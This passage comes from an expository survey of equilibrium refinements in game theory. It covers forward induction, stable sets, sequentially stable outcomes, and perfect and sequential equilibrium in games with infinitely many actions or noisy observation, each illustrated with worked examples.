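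But if player 1 gives up a sure 2 to play and then yields, player 1 gets at most 1. The only sensible reason to play is to insist and hope for 3. If player 2 realizes this, player 2 yields, so player 1 should play.

Forward induction can make even a wasteful option valuable. Suppose player 1 has no sure 2 but can publicly burn 1 unit of payoff before the game. Burning and then yielding gives player 1 at most 0, while not burning and insisting a quarter of the time guarantees an average of 3/4. So a player 1 who burns must intend to insist, and player 2 yields, which gives player 1 a payoff of 3 − 1 = 2. Not burning and then yielding gives player 1 at most 1, so a player 1 who doesn't burn must also intend to insist, and player 2 yields again. Player 1 therefore gets 3 without burning anything, because burning was possible.

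The argument is ingenious, but it requires player 2 to draw an elaborate conclusion from the fact that player 1 didn't do something pointless. I doubt many real opponents would follow it, though that is not an objection to it as an account of perfectly rational play.

### Why no single equilibrium may withstand every tremble

A more demanding approach requires an equilibrium to survive every pattern of mistakes, which avoids having to choose among them. Akira Okada proposed this in 1981 under the name strictly perfect equilibrium. A profile is strictly perfect if, for every sequence of vanishing trembles, the perturbed games have exact equilibria that converge to it.

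In the beer–quiche game, no single equilibrium survives for all relative sizes of the trembles. The equilibrium in which both types have quiche fails when the strong type slips to beer more often than the weak type does. The outcome in which both types have beer and player 2 runs does survive, but player 2's reply to quiche depends on the slips. If the weak type slips to quiche more than nine times as often as the strong type, player 2 always fights after quiche. If the ratio is below nine, player 2 fights half the time in the limit, so no single strategy for player 2 fits both cases.

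Considering only outcomes solves the problem here, but not in a game that Dilmé takes from a 1991 book by van Damme. Player 1 chooses Up or Down, and player 2 sees the choice and either helps or refuses. Player 2 prefers to help after either choice. Player 1 gets 1 with help and 0 without it, so Up and Down give player 1 the same payoff.

If player 2 refuses by mistake with probability 0.02 after Up and 0.01 after Down, player 1 gets 0.98 from Up and 0.99 from Down, and therefore chooses Down as often as possible. Swapping the probabilities makes Up better. However small the trembles are, player 1 does better with the action after which refusal is less likely. If refusal stays more likely after one action as the trembles shrink, an outcome in which player 1 chooses that action with positive probability is not a limit of exact equilibria. Therefore, no outcome is such a limit under every pattern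 of trembles.

### Stable sets of equilibria

In 1986, Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens responded by selecting stable sets of equilibria instead of single ones. A stable set is a closed set of equilibria such that every game with small enough trembles on complete plans has an equilibrium near the set, and no smaller closed set has this property. In beer–quiche, two profiles can form a stable set. Both types have beer in each profile, but player 2 always fights after quiche in one and fights half the time in the other. In the game with Up and Down, a stable set must include both choices.

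Some stable sets contain no subgame-perfect equilibrium. Van Damme shows this with a three-player game that Kohlberg and Mertens attribute to Faruk Gul. Player 3 either takes a certain payoff of 2, leaving the others with 0, or starts a game in which all three simultaneously choose a or b.

| Choices after player 3 starts the game | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three match | 3 | 3 | 0 |
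| Players 1 and 2 differ | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Players 1 and 2 match, but player 3 differs | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, everyone chooses a or b with equal probability. Player 3 then expects 5/2 + 1/4 = 2.75 from starting the game, so player 3 starts it.

Suppose players 1 and 2 both plan a. Player 3 could get at most 1 by starting the game, so player 3 takes the 2. The same holds if they both plan b. Let p be the probability that player 3 chooses a after starting the game by mistake. If players 1 and 2 both choose a, each expects 3p and would get 1 by switching, so they are willing to choose a when p is at least 1/3. Likewise, they are willing to choose b when p is at most 2/3. At least one of these conditions always holds. Player 3 taking the 2 while the others both plan a, and player 3 taking the 2 while they both plan b, are therefore two profiles that form a stable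 set, although neither is credible within the subgame.

The definition only requires each perturbed game to have some equilibrium near the set, and these equilibria can jump from one profile to the other as p changes. Mertens later strengthened it by requiring, roughly, that the equilibria cover the perturbed games in a way that no continuous deformation can undo. Every set that is stable under this stricter definition contains a sequential equilibrium, but Dilmé calls the stricter definition "remarkably involved" and difficult to use.

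Kohlberg and Mertens's original definition is hard to use too. Proving directly that a set is stable means checking every pattern of trembles and then showing that no smaller set passes the same check. Ruling out all the alternatives is usually no easier, because a game can have many candidate sets. Dilmé points out that even for beer–quiche, a complete proof has to exclude stable sets that combine equilibria from the beer and quiche outcomes.

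### Sequentially stable outcomes

Dilmé makes a single outcome possible by relaxing optimality instead. An outcome is sequential if nearly optimal play approaches it along some sequence of trembles on actions, and sequentially stable if this holds for every such sequence. In symbols, for every sequence of floors ξ₁, ξ₂, … going to zero, there must be tolerances ε₁, ε₂, … going to zero and profiles σ₁, σ₂, … such that

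σ_n is a sequential ε_n-equilibrium of the game with floors ξ_n, and its outcome converges to the outcome being tested.

The tolerances and profiles can depend on the floors, so player 2 may respond to quiche differently under different patterns of slips.

In the game with Up and Down, the payoffs from the two choices differ by at most the larger of player 2's two slip probabilities. A tolerance of that size makes both choices acceptable and still vanishes in the limit. Up, Down and any mixture of them are therefore sequentially stable, as long as player 2 helps. In beer–quiche, the strong type loses about 1 by having quiche if player 2 would run after seeing beer. The quiche equilibrium still fails because a vanishing tolerance eventually becomes smaller than that loss.

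Every finite game has a sequentially stable outcome. To prove this, Dilmé first treats each information set as a separate player and slightly changes the payoffs to avoid exceptional cases. For such payoffs, Kohlberg and Mertens's results provide a stable set whose equilibria all have the same outcome, so exact equilibria approach that outcome under every pattern of trembles. Dilmé then lets the payoffs return to their true values. The outcomes have a convergent subsequence, and its limit is the candidate for the sequentially stable outcome.

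To check the candidate, we fix any sequence of trembles. For each changed version of the payoffs, we choose trembles from the sequence that are small enough for an exact equilibrium under those payoffs to have nearly the right outcome. That equilibrium is nearly optimal under the true payoffs, and the gap from optimal shrinks to zero as the payoff changes do.

For example, the analyst can give player 1 a bonus of 0.001 for playing Up. Once the probability of player 2's slips is below 0.001, Up is strictly better than Down, whichever slip is more common. Repeating this with smaller bonuses and even rarer slips shows that Up is sequentially stable.

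### Deleting actions that are never a best response

Since a sequentially stable outcome exists, an analyst can identify one by eliminating the other outcomes. A rule that Dilmé proves helps with this. A sequentially stable outcome remains sequentially stable after the analyst deletes an action that is not optimal in any sequential equilibrium with that outcome.

This holds because any trembles for the smaller game can be extended to the original game by making slips to the deleted action far rarer than all others. Under these trembles too, nearly optimal play must approach the outcome. Late in the sequence, players choose the deleted action only with the tiny minimum probability the trembles require, since it is not close to optimal. Paths through that action then affect beliefs negligibly, so nearly the same play works in the smaller game.

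In the quiche outcome, the weak type gets 3 and could get at most 2 from beer. If this outcome were sequentially stable, it would remain so after deleting the weak type's beer option. But then only the strong type could have beer, so player 2 would run on seeing beer, and the strong type would switch to beer. The quiche outcome is therefore not sequentially stable.

Beer is the only remaining candidate, because the game has no sequential outcomes besides beer and quiche. The types can't choose different breakfasts with certainty, because player 2 would fight the weak type and run from the strong one, and the weak type would copy the strong type. If the weak type randomised, the strong type would strictly prefer beer, so quiche would reveal weakness. Player 2 would then fight after quiche and run after beer, and the weak type would no longer be indifferent. If the strong type randomised, the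 weak type would strictly prefer quiche, so beer would reveal strength. Player 2 would then run after beer, and the strong type would no longer be indifferent. The existence theorem therefore makes beer the unique sequentially stable outcome. Dilmé also proves that a unique sequentially stable outcome is a limit of exact equilibria under every pattern of trembles, so the tolerance isn't needed here.

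The elimination of quiche closely resembles Cho and Kreps's Intuitive Criterion. After an unexpected message, that test excludes any sender type that gets more in equilibrium than it could get from the message under any reasonable reply. The outcome fails if no belief about the remaining types can sustain it. A stricter test, D1, excludes a type if some other type would strictly gain from the message whenever the first type would at least break even. Sequentially stable outcomes pass both tests.

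Sequential stability can also reject outcomes that pass these tests. In one of Dilmé's examples, the sender is equally likely to be type 0 or type 1 and can send a free message or a costly one, which reduces either type's payoff by 0.2. The receiver replies with the number on a fine grid between 0 and 1 that is closest to the probability that the sender is type 1. Type 0 gets 1 if the reply is at least 1/3, and type 1 gets 1 if it is between 1/4 and 3/4. In one outcome, both types send the costly message and the receiver replies with 1/2, so each type gets 0.8 after the message cost. Some replies to the free message would benefit only type 0 and others only type 1, so D1 excludes neither type.

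Now suppose type 1 sends the free message by mistake much more often than type 0 does. If type 0 strictly preferred the costly message, the receiver would attribute the free one to type 1 and reply with 1, and type 0 would switch. So type 0 has to be nearly indifferent, which requires a reply of at least 1/3 about 80% of the time. Given the receiver's belief, only neighbouring numbers are optimal replies, so the replies must lie just below and just above 1/3. But type 1 gets 1 from any of these replies and 0.8 from the costly message, so it would switch, and the outcome is not sequentially stable.

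Other approaches try to explain where beliefs about surprising messages come from. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) list models in which noise makes every signal possible, models in which observing signals is costly, and models in which players learn what an unusual signal means. A learning model could determine the relative frequencies of different deviations, which the game tree alone does not specify.

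### What sequential stability does not rule out

Sequential stability can depend on how a player's choices are arranged in the tree. In the earlier game where player 1 can take a sure 2, player 1 might choose among "take", "play and insist" and "play and yield" in a single step. Slips to "insist" can then be more than three times as likely as slips to "yield". If they are, player 2 prefers to yield and player 1 prefers to play, so taking the 2 is not sequentially stable.

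If player 1 first decides whether to play and only later whether to insist, taking the 2 is sequentially stable. Once player 1 has chosen to play, there is an equilibrium in which player 1 yields and player 2 insists. Each would strictly lose by switching, so small trembles can't upset it. Player 2 treats the decision to play as an accident and expects player 1 to do what is best from then on. Dilmé gives a similar example and accepts this dependence on the tree as a consequence of using trembles on actions. That seems hard to accept for anyone who finds forward induction convincing, because the reasons for giving up a sure 2 are the same whether player 1 decides in one step or two.

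Weakly dominated actions can also survive under sequential stability. Suppose player 1 can take a sure payoff of 1 or rely on player 2, who will provide 1 unless they slip. The sure payoff is strictly better under every tremble, but the advantage vanishes as the trembles shrink, so relying on player 2 is sequentially stable. Dilmé replies that a tiny bonus for relying on player 2 would make it the better choice. More generally, an outcome is sequentially stable exactly when, for all small trembles, some slight change in payoffs gives the perturbed game an exact equilibrium with nearly that outcome.

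In a simultaneous-move game, nearly optimal play can approach every Nash equilibrium under any trembles, so sequential stability keeps even (B, R) in Myerson's example. It is therefore useful mainly in games where players react to what others have done.

### Stability without choosing trembles

Govindan and Wilson's 2025 axioms require each selected set of equilibria to be connected and to contain a quasi-perfect equilibrium. They also require that adding irrelevant strategies or irrelevant players not change the selection. For generic payoffs, a rule that meets these axioms can select only outcomes that are stable in Mertens's stricter sense.

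It can be difficult to decide when a strategy is irrelevant. Suppose player 1 has only one strategy, and player 2 gets 2 from either Left or Right. Suppose we then add a second strategy that is strictly worse for player 1. If player 2 would get 1 from Left and 0 from Right against it, any chance of a slip to the new strategy breaks player 2's tie in favour of Left, so the strategy matters even though player 1 would never choose it. If player 2 would get 2 from both columns, the tie remains and the new strategy doesn't matter. Govindan and Wilson's axiom covers only additions that, like this last one, leave the players' preferences over their original strategies unchanged, including their preferences given the beliefs they hold after unexpected moves.

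In *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, Pahl and Pimienta (2025) call a connected set of equilibria hyperstable if it withstands all small changes in payoffs, even after the analyst adds duplicates of the players' existing mixed strategies to the game. Checking this directly would mean examining infinitely many enlarged games. For two players and generic payoffs, however, they prove that a component (a maximal connected set of equilibria) is hyperstable exactly when its index is not zero.

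The index is a whole number that measures how robustly a connected set of equilibria, called a component, survives small changes to the game. If a curve crosses a line once going up and once going down, a small bend in the curve can remove both crossings, so they count as +1 and −1 and cancel out. A single crossing can't be removed this way. In a game, an equilibrium in which every player would strictly lose by switching strategies has index +1, and the indices of all the components add up to +1.

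Pahl and Pimienta apply this to a version of the game in which player 2 also gets 2 if player 1 takes the sure 2. The equilibrium in which player 1 plays and insists and player 2 yields has index +1, because each player would strictly lose by switching. The equilibria in which player 1 takes the 2 form the only other component, so its index must be zero. Some small change in the payoffs of an equivalent game therefore removes all equilibria near that component. This test rejects the same outcome as forward induction, without specifying how often player 1 makes each mistake.

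## What happens when there are infinitely many actions?

Selten's floors give every action a minimum positive probability, which is impossible when players can choose any price, bid or quantity in an interval, as economists often let them do. At most ten actions can each have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can each have 1/100 or more, and so on, so only countably many actions can have positive probability, while an interval contains uncountably many. However the analyst sets the trembles, a firm may still see its rival charge a price that had probability zero, and Bayes' rule again gives zero over zero.

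The trouble comes from having infinitely many actions at a single move, not from the length of the game. *Local Distributed Algorithms for Selfish Agents* proves that, given continuity and some technical conditions, symmetric games with a finite set of actions have a perfect equilibrium even if they go on forever.

### Why a finite grid can give the wrong answer

Myerson and Reny show that limiting players to a grid of actions, such as prices in whole cents, and then making the grid finer can fail. In their example, nature picks θ = 1 with probability 1/4 and θ = 2 with probability 3/4. Player 1 doesn't see θ and chooses a number x from 0 to 1. Player 2 sees only x^θ, which is x if θ = 1 and x² if θ = 2, and then guesses θ. Player 2 gets 1 for a correct guess, and player 1 gets 1 whenever player 2 guesses that θ = 1.

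Suppose x must be a multiple of 0.1. If player 1 chooses 0.9 and θ = 1, player 2 sees 0.9. No multiple of 0.1 has 0.9 as its square, so player 2 knows that θ = 1 and guesses correctly. Player 1 can therefore get at least 1/4.

Player 1 can't get more than 1/4. Choosing 0 or 1 reveals nothing about θ, so player 2 guesses 2 and player 1 gets 0. Suppose 0.6 is the smallest other number that player 1 uses in equilibrium. If θ = 2, player 2 sees 0.36, which player 1 never produces when θ = 1, so player 2 guesses 2. Choosing 0.6 then gives player 1 at most 1/4, and so does every other number that player 1 uses, because they must all give the same expected payoff. The argument works on any finite grid with at least one number between 0 and 1, so making the grid finer leaves the payoff at exactly 1/4.

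In the original game, player 1 could choose √0.9, which is about 0.949. Player 2 would then see 0.9 when θ = 2 and guess wrong, giving player 1 at least 3/4. The grid equilibrium depends on the grid not containing √0.9.

Player 1 gets 0 in every Nash equilibrium of the original game. Let v be player 1's equilibrium payoff and f(s) the probability that player 2 guesses 1 after seeing s. Player 1 could choose √s and get at least ¾f(s), so f(s) is at most 4v/3 for every s. Guesses made when θ = 1 therefore contribute at most ¼ × 4v/3 = v/3 to player 1's payoff, and the rest must come from wrong guesses when θ = 2. If v is positive, player 2 must sometimes guess 1 after almost every signal that arises when θ = 2. Player 2 will do so only if θ = 1 is at least as likely as θ = 2 given that signal. Summed over all these signals, this condition requires θ = 1 to have a probability of at least 3/4,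 but its probability is only 1/4, so v must be 0.

Limiting players to finitely many strategies, instead of finitely many actions, doesn't help either. *Sequential Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games with Infinite Sets of Types and Actions* (Myerson and Reny, 2015) gives the example of a seller who knows the quality θ of an object, which is worth θ to the seller and 1.5θ to the buyer. The analyst can add to any finite list of strategies one that sets a price between θ and 1.5θ, except at very low qualities, and uses only prices that appear nowhere else on the list. The buyer can safely accept those prices, because only this strategy produces them. But if all strategies were available, the seller would ask for the highest of those prices whatever the quality. The finite game has an equilibrium with these trades only because it leaves that strategy out.

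Myerson and Reny conclude that nobody has found a reliable general way to approximate an infinite game by finite ones. They therefore work with the infinite game directly and compare each strategy with all the alternatives the rules allow.

### Trembles that reach every interval

A tremble can't give positive probability to every point in an interval, but it can give positive probability to every subinterval of positive length, as the uniform distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1 does. A strategy has full support if it gives positive probability to every nonempty open set of actions, which on a line means every open interval.

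In simultaneous games, this is enough to restate Selten's definition. Carbonell-Nicolau (2011), in *The Existence of Perfect Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, gives each player i a full-support distribution ν_i and a small number δ_i. In the perturbed game, player i may use a mixed strategy μ_i only if

μ_i(B) ≥ δ_iν_i(B) for every set of actions B.

A perfect equilibrium is again a limit of exact equilibria of such games as every δ_i goes to zero.

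In one of Carbonell-Nicolau's examples, two players choose numbers x₁ and x₂ from 0 to 1. Player 1 gets x₁(1 − 2x₂) and player 2 gets −x₁x₂². Choosing x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 is a Nash equilibrium because player 1 would lose by raising x₁, and player 2 gets 0 whatever x₂ is. But if player 1 trembles at all, x₁ is positive on average, so player 2 strictly prefers 0 to 1 and the equilibrium is not perfect. Carbonell-Nicolau notes that the equilibria of the perturbed games have to be exact. If players could fall short of their best payoff by an amount that shrinks to zero, every Nash equilibrium would survive, just as in finite simultaneous games.

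Simon and Stinchcombe (1995), in *Equilibrium Refinement for Infinite Normal-Form Games*, compare three ways of defining perfection in infinite simultaneous games. In the strong approach, players put high probability on exact best responses. In the weak approach, they put high probability on actions close to best responses. The third approach takes limits of larger and larger finite games. Simon and Stinchcombe prefer the strong approach. Carbonell-Nicolau (2011) proves in *Perfect and limit admissible perfect equilibria in discontinuous games* that this approach is equivalent to the definition with δ_i and ν_i.

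Perfection is weaker with infinitely many actions than in finite simultaneous games, where it rules out all weakly dominated strategies. Simon and Stinchcombe found a game with continuous payoffs whose only Nash equilibrium uses weakly dominated strategies, so a concept that always selects an equilibrium has to allow them. They therefore require only that players use undominated strategies or limits of undominated strategies. With continuous payoffs, strong perfect equilibria meet this requirement, but equilibria obtained as limits from finite games may not.

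Payoffs in economic models often jump. For example, a firm that undercuts its rival by a cent may take the whole market. The perturbed games may then have no equilibria, so Carbonell-Nicolau's existence results need conditions on how payoffs jump. Trembles can also fail to rule out weakly dominated choices. In one of his games, choosing 1/2 gives player 1 a payoff of 1 if player 2 chooses exactly 0, and a payoff of 0 otherwise. Any number below 1/2 always gives player 1 a payoff of 0, so 1/2 weakly dominates all of them. But if player 2 trembles uniformly, a tremble lands on exactly 0 with probability zero, so 1/2 does no better against trembles than the dominated choices. An equilibrium in which player 1 chooses 0 is therefore perfect, even though every number near 0 is dominated too.

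When players observe earlier moves, missing single points causes more serious problems. Myerson and Reny give a game in which nature draws θ uniformly from 0 to 1, player 1 sees θ and chooses x, and player 2 sees both and chooses y. Both players get 1 if all three numbers are equal and 0 otherwise. Player 2 should match when x = θ, so player 1 should match too. But suppose each player ignores what they have seen and draws a number uniformly. Both get 0, and player 1 can't gain by matching θ because player 2 won't follow. Player 1's draw gives every interval positive probability but equals θ with probability 0, so player 2's failure to match when x = θ is never tested. The profile therefore passes every full-support test, although it isn't subgame perfect.

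One defence of such a profile is that nobody can hit an exact number. Myerson and Reny prove that these failures have no effect if every choice is subject to a suitable tiny error, such as landing somewhere within a millionth of the intended number. But then the players can't make every choice the rules allow, which amounts to analysing a different game.

### Why nature has to tremble too

To test player 2's response to an exact match, single points must have positive probability. If only players tremble, this creates a bias, which Myerson and Reny demonstrate with another game. Player 1 either declines to name a number, for a payoff of 1, or names a number x from 0 to 1, for a payoff of −x. If player 1 declines, nature draws a number uniformly from the same range. Player 2 sees the number and guesses where it came from. If it came from nature, player 2 gains 1/2 for a correct guess and loses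 1/2 for a wrong one. If it came from player 1, the gain or loss is x + 1/2.

Declining is always better for player 1, so player 2 should guess that the number came from nature. But if player 2 sees 0.3, nature had zero probability of drawing that number, while a player 1 who trembles to 0.3 names it with positive probability, so by Bayes' rule player 2 is certain that player 1 named it. The same reasoning applies to every other number, so player 2 would always guess player 1. Yet before seeing the number, player 2 is almost certain that it will come from nature, and always guessing player 1 loses 1/2 instead of winning 1/2. No equilibrium can make player 2's guesses optimal both before and after seeing the number.

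Kreps and Wilson didn't face this difficulty because they assumed that nature has finitely many moves, each with positive probability, so any vanishing tremble becomes negligible in comparison. Myerson and Reny solve it by letting nature's probabilities tremble too. Suppose nature produces exactly 0.3 with an extra probability of 0.1, and player 1 names it with probability 0.01. On seeing 0.3, player 2 believes there is about a 91% chance that it came from nature and guesses accordingly. As both trembles shrink, player 2 keeps making the right guess if nature's tremble shrinks no faster than player 1's.

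### A list of trembles that keeps growing

Exact optimality is too strict a requirement in many infinite games, so Myerson and Reny start from their conditional ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by switching after an event of positive probability. This condition does not restrict behavior after signals with probability zero. To test that behavior, the analyst can choose a finite list of actions and let players tremble only to those actions. A longer list tests more responses, and any particular action can be added and kept as the list grows, although no finite list contains every action.

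An ordinary sequence of finite lists would not be enough, because all the lists together would contain only countably many actions and leave out most of the interval. Myerson and Reny instead use a net, which is like a sequence except that two steps may come in neither order, as long as some step comes after both. Each step is a pair (n, F), where n is a whole number and F is a finite list of actions. Players follow b, the profile being tested, with probability 1 − 1/n and otherwise choose at random from the available actions in F. One step comes later than another if its n is at least as large and its list contains the other's list.

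A net of perturbed strategies is admissible for b if it meets two conditions. First, the probabilities of all sets of actions must converge to those under b, uniformly across signals. Second, for each available action at each signal, there must be a step after which the action always has positive probability. The conditions for nature's perturbed probabilities are similar, but they need to cover only almost every state, so the analyst can leave out states that everyone knows to be impossible.

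A profile b is a perfect conditional ε-equilibrium if there is an admissible net of strategy profiles and nature's probabilities in which every strategy profile is a conditional ε-equilibrium of the correspondingly perturbed game. This rules out the profile that gives both players 0 in the matching game, because at some step the net gives an exact match positive probability, and player 2 must then respond to it almost optimally.

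Every perfect conditional ε-equilibrium is subgame perfect up to ε, meaning that no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy in any subgame, except possibly in a set of subgames that play reaches with probability zero under every strategy profile. In finite games where all of nature's moves have positive probability, the limits of these ε-equilibria as ε goes to zero are exactly the strategy profiles of sequential equilibria.

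Myerson and Reny prove existence for what they call regular projective games. In these games, a player's signal is a list of some earlier actions and chance moves, or components of them. Action sets are compact, payoffs are continuous, and nature's moves have a continuous density whose zero values are separate from its positive ones. The class includes all finite multi-stage games, many signalling games and finitely repeated games. It excludes the game with the signal x^θ, because that signal combines an action with a chance move. Some condition on nature is needed, since Robert Simon and Grzegorz Tomkowicz found a game with private information that has no ε-equilibrium for small ε.

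The existence proof does use a finite game. The analyst divides the outcomes into many small cells, finds an equilibrium of the resulting finite game, and shows that no strategy in the infinite game improves on it by more than ε. The grid in the earlier example lacked this last step.

### Limits that no strategy can produce

A sequential equilibrium can't always be defined as the limit of the strategies as ε goes to zero, because that limit may not exist. Myerson and Reny explain why in a 2015 draft, using an example from Christopher Harris, Philip Reny and Arthur Robson.

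Player 1 chooses a number from −1 to 1 while player 2 chooses L or R. Players 3 and 4 see these choices and then choose L or R themselves. Both prefer L if player 1's number is negative and R if it is positive, and are indifferent if it is zero. Player 2 wants to match player 3. Player 1 wants player 2 not to match, but cares less about this the closer the number is to zero. Player 1's payoff also falls by the square of the number, and by another 10 if players 3 and 4 choose differently.

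Player 1's solution is to choose a tiny positive or negative number with equal probability. Players 3 and 4 then always agree, and player 2 can't predict their choice. The closer the number is to zero, the less player 1 loses, but zero itself doesn't work. If players 3 and 4 always chose L after zero, player 2 would choose L too, and player 1 would switch to a small positive number. If they tossed separate coins, they would differ half the time, and player 1 would lose 5 on average.

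As ε shrinks, player 1's number goes to zero. In the limit, players 3 and 4 still make the same random choice, but they have lost the signal that let them coordinate. Myerson and Reny call this "strategic entanglement". No strategy profile produces the limiting behaviour, and the game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium.

They therefore take limits of outcome distributions instead of strategies. At least one such limit exists whenever perfect conditional ε-equilibria exist for every ε, but it may not be an ordinary probability distribution. In this example, the limit gives probability 1/2 to player 1's number lying strictly between 0 and h, however small h is, and probability 1/2 to it lying strictly between −h and 0. No number lies in all the positive intervals, so an ordinary distribution would have to give them probabilities that shrink to zero as h does. The limit is only finitely additive,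 meaning that probabilities add up correctly for finitely many separate events but not necessarily for infinitely many.

### When chance explains too much

Letting nature tremble also supports some equilibria that look wrong. In one of Myerson and Reny's examples, nature draws θ₁ and θ₂ independently and uniformly from −1 to 3. Player 1 sees θ₁ and chooses x = −1 or 1. Player 2 sees only x and chooses y = −1 or 1. Player 1 gets xy and player 2 gets θ₂y. Neither player learns anything about θ₂, whose average is 1, so player 2 should choose y = 1. Player 1 should then choose x = 1, which gives each player an expected payoff of 1.

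Now suppose player 1 chooses −1 unless θ₁ is exactly −1, and player 2 always chooses the opposite of x. Player 1 gets −1 either way, so has no reason to change. A small tremble by nature can justify player 2's response of −1 to x = 1, which otherwise looks like a mistake, by putting extra probability on the single case θ₁ = θ₂ = −1. On seeing x = 1, player 2 can then infer that θ₁ is −1 and hence that θ₂ is −1, so −1 is the right response. The bad profile is therefore a perfect conditional ε-equilibrium for every ε.

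θ₁ and θ₂ are independent under the original distribution, but this doesn't determine what to infer about one from a probability-zero value of the other. Myerson and Reny resolve this by adding a permitted net of nature's trembles to the description of the game. Their canonical net changes each component of nature's choice independently, rarely, and only to nearby values.

Independence alone wouldn't be enough. In a second example, θ₁ and θ₂ lie between 0 and 1 and are equal half the time and independent otherwise. Player 2 should choose y = 1 whenever the expected value of θ₂ − θ₁ given θ₁ is above −1/3, and it is never below −1/4. But a rare tremble that moves only θ₁, to 1, lowers the expected difference to −1/2 and supports the wrong response. Keeping trembles local prevents this, and the existence theorem still holds with the canonical net. However, the analyst then has to decide what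 players could learn from seemingly impossible moves by nature, in addition to specifying how likely nature's moves are.

### When information changes suddenly

*Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck, 2026) traces these difficulties to information that changes abruptly when actions change only slightly. In its simplest example, Ann chooses a number *a* from 0 to 1 while Bob chooses *b*, either 0 or 1. Ann then sees the product *ab* and tries to match Bob's choice. She loses *a* in any case, plus 1 if she fails to match. Bob gets 1 if she fails.

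If a is 0.001, the product is 0.001 or 0, so Ann learns what Bob chose and loses only 0.001. Any smaller positive number would also reveal his choice and she would lose less, so no positive number is best. If she chooses 0, the product is always 0 and she learns nothing. Bob can then toss a coin and make her fail half the time, and she would rather lose 0.001 to see his choice. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium, even though all its payoffs are continuous.

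The signalling game without a sequential equilibrium, from van Damme and Alejandro Manelli, has a subtler jump. Ann's type t is −1 or 1 with equal probability. She learns it and chooses a number a from −1 to 1. Bob sees a but not t, and chooses b, which is −1 or 1. Ann gets −|t − b + a| and Bob gets ab, so he matches the sign of a and is indifferent when a is 0. Type 1 wants Bob to choose 1. Any positive a makes him do so and gives her −a. Type −1 can likewise use any negative a, so each type wants a to be as close to zero as possible. If both types choose 0, Bob can't tell them apart, and his choice must be wrong for one of them. That type gets −2 and would gain by moving slightly away from zero. Bob uses a only as a cue, and the cue disappears in the limit, as it does for players 3 and 4.

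Greinecker and colleagues rule out such jumps by requiring noisy observation. For each period, they fix a probability distribution μ over signals and assume that, after history h,

P(signal in E | h) = ∫_E g(h, s) dμ(s),

where the density g varies continuously with past actions and a technical condition limits its size. A small change in an action then changes the probability of any set of signals only slightly. If Ann saw ab plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, choosing a = 0.001 would raise her chance of guessing an evenly mixed b from 50% to only about 50.2%. She would have to pay a substantial amount to learn anything useful.

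This assumption excludes games in which players perfectly observe a choice from a continuum. Each perfectly observed action would need its own point of positive probability under μ, and μ can have only countably many such points. This rules out a large class of games, including standard signalling games with a continuum of messages and models where a firm sees its rival's exact price. Myerson and Reny's theorem covers many of these games, but Greinecker and colleagues allow infinitely many periods, countably many players, and available actions that depend on the player's own history and current signal.

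With noisy observation, full-support trembles by the players are enough, and nature doesn't need to tremble. An information set here includes the player's own past actions, so there are too many information sets for a profile to reach each one with positive probability. Greinecker and colleagues call a collection of information sets strategically relevant if some profile reaches it with positive probability and slightly different past actions by the player would also belong to it. Every full-support profile reaches all these collections with positive probability. A sequential equilibrium is then a limit of profiles that reach them all and that, for every ε > 0, eventually come within ε of optimal play at each one.

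To make sure that the limits are real strategies, they describe each player's behaviour as a joint distribution over that player's signals and actions, with the signals drawn from μ regardless of what others do. Densities then account for how the signals depend on other players' moves. For example, suppose Bob gets a correct signal of Ann's move with probability 0.9, and μ gives each of the two signals probability 1/2. The density is 1.8 for the correct signal and 0.2 for the wrong one. If Bob always chooses L after the signal for L, the joint distribution gives that combination probability 1/2. Multiplying by 1.8 gives its true probability when Ann plays L, which is 0.9. Players act independently in this description, and expected payoffs vary continuously with their behaviour, so a limit can't contain coordination that the players have no means of achieving.

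The existence proof uses deviant sets. With small probability, nature makes a player follow a fixed full-support strategy up to some period and then releases them. Nature holds the player until period τ with probability 1/n^τ, so longer holds are much less likely. Suppose n = 10 and a player moves in periods 1, 3, 5 and so on. Nature holds this player until period 3 with probability 1/1,000 and until period 5 with probability 1/100,000. If play reaches an information set in period 3 that only a held player could reach, the player is free to optimise there with probability of about 99%. This probability approaches 1 as n grows. These deviants act like players who slipped earlier and then recovered, which is why the limit passes tests at information sets that the player's own plan would have avoided.

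For finite games, this definition selects the same strategy profiles as Kreps and Wilson's, except that it doesn't specify what players do at information sets that their own strategies rule out. Greinecker and colleagues can calculate beliefs at every step toward the limit, but those beliefs have no useful limit that makes the equilibrium exactly optimal. An analyst therefore can't judge an equilibrium by whether its beliefs are plausible.

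### Does noise remove the advantage of moving first?

Greinecker and colleagues apply their definition to two firms that choose quantities one after the other. Suppose the price is 12 minus the total quantity and production is free. If the firms chose simultaneously, each would produce 4 and earn 16. If the second firm sees the first firm's choice exactly, the first produces 6 and earns 18, and the second responds with 3 and earns 9.

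Giovanni Maggi showed in 1999 that a little noise in the observation seems to destroy the first firm's advantage. In every Nash equilibrium without randomisation, both firms produce the simultaneous-move quantity. If the first firm is certain to produce some quantity, the second has no reason to respond to small variations in the signal, so the first gains nothing by influencing it. In the example, the first firm again earns 16.

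But this equilibrium may rely on foolish responses to unexpected signals. Suppose the noise is never larger than 0.01, and the second firm sees a signal of 6. It knows that the first firm produced within 0.01 of 6, so its best response is about 3. A sequential equilibrium requires nearly that response, because full-support trembles give signals around 6 positive probability. The first firm can therefore earn almost 18 by producing 6, so it must earn at least that much in any sequential equilibrium. Greinecker and colleagues prove that if the range of the noise is small enough, the first firm's payoff in every sequential equilibrium is close to or above its payoff under perfect observation. By Maggi's result, such an equilibrium must involve randomisation.

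The argument relies on some signals being impossible after some quantities. In Kyle Bagwell's original 1995 model, every signal can follow every quantity, so no signal is off-path and sequential equilibrium rules out no Nash equilibria.

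## How small must the trembles be when the equilibrium is computed?

A definition can let the trembles go to zero, but a computer using ordinary numbers has to work with some positive tremble. The result is an equilibrium of that one perturbed game and may be far from the limit.

Suppose player 1 can stop, in which case nobody pays anything, or gamble. If player 1 gambles, player 2 can either collect 1 from player 1 or pay player 1 99. Player 2 prefers to collect, so player 1 should stop. But if every action has a floor of ε, player 2 pays by mistake with probability ε, and gambling gives player 1 an expected payoff of

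99ε − (1 − ε) = 100ε − 1.

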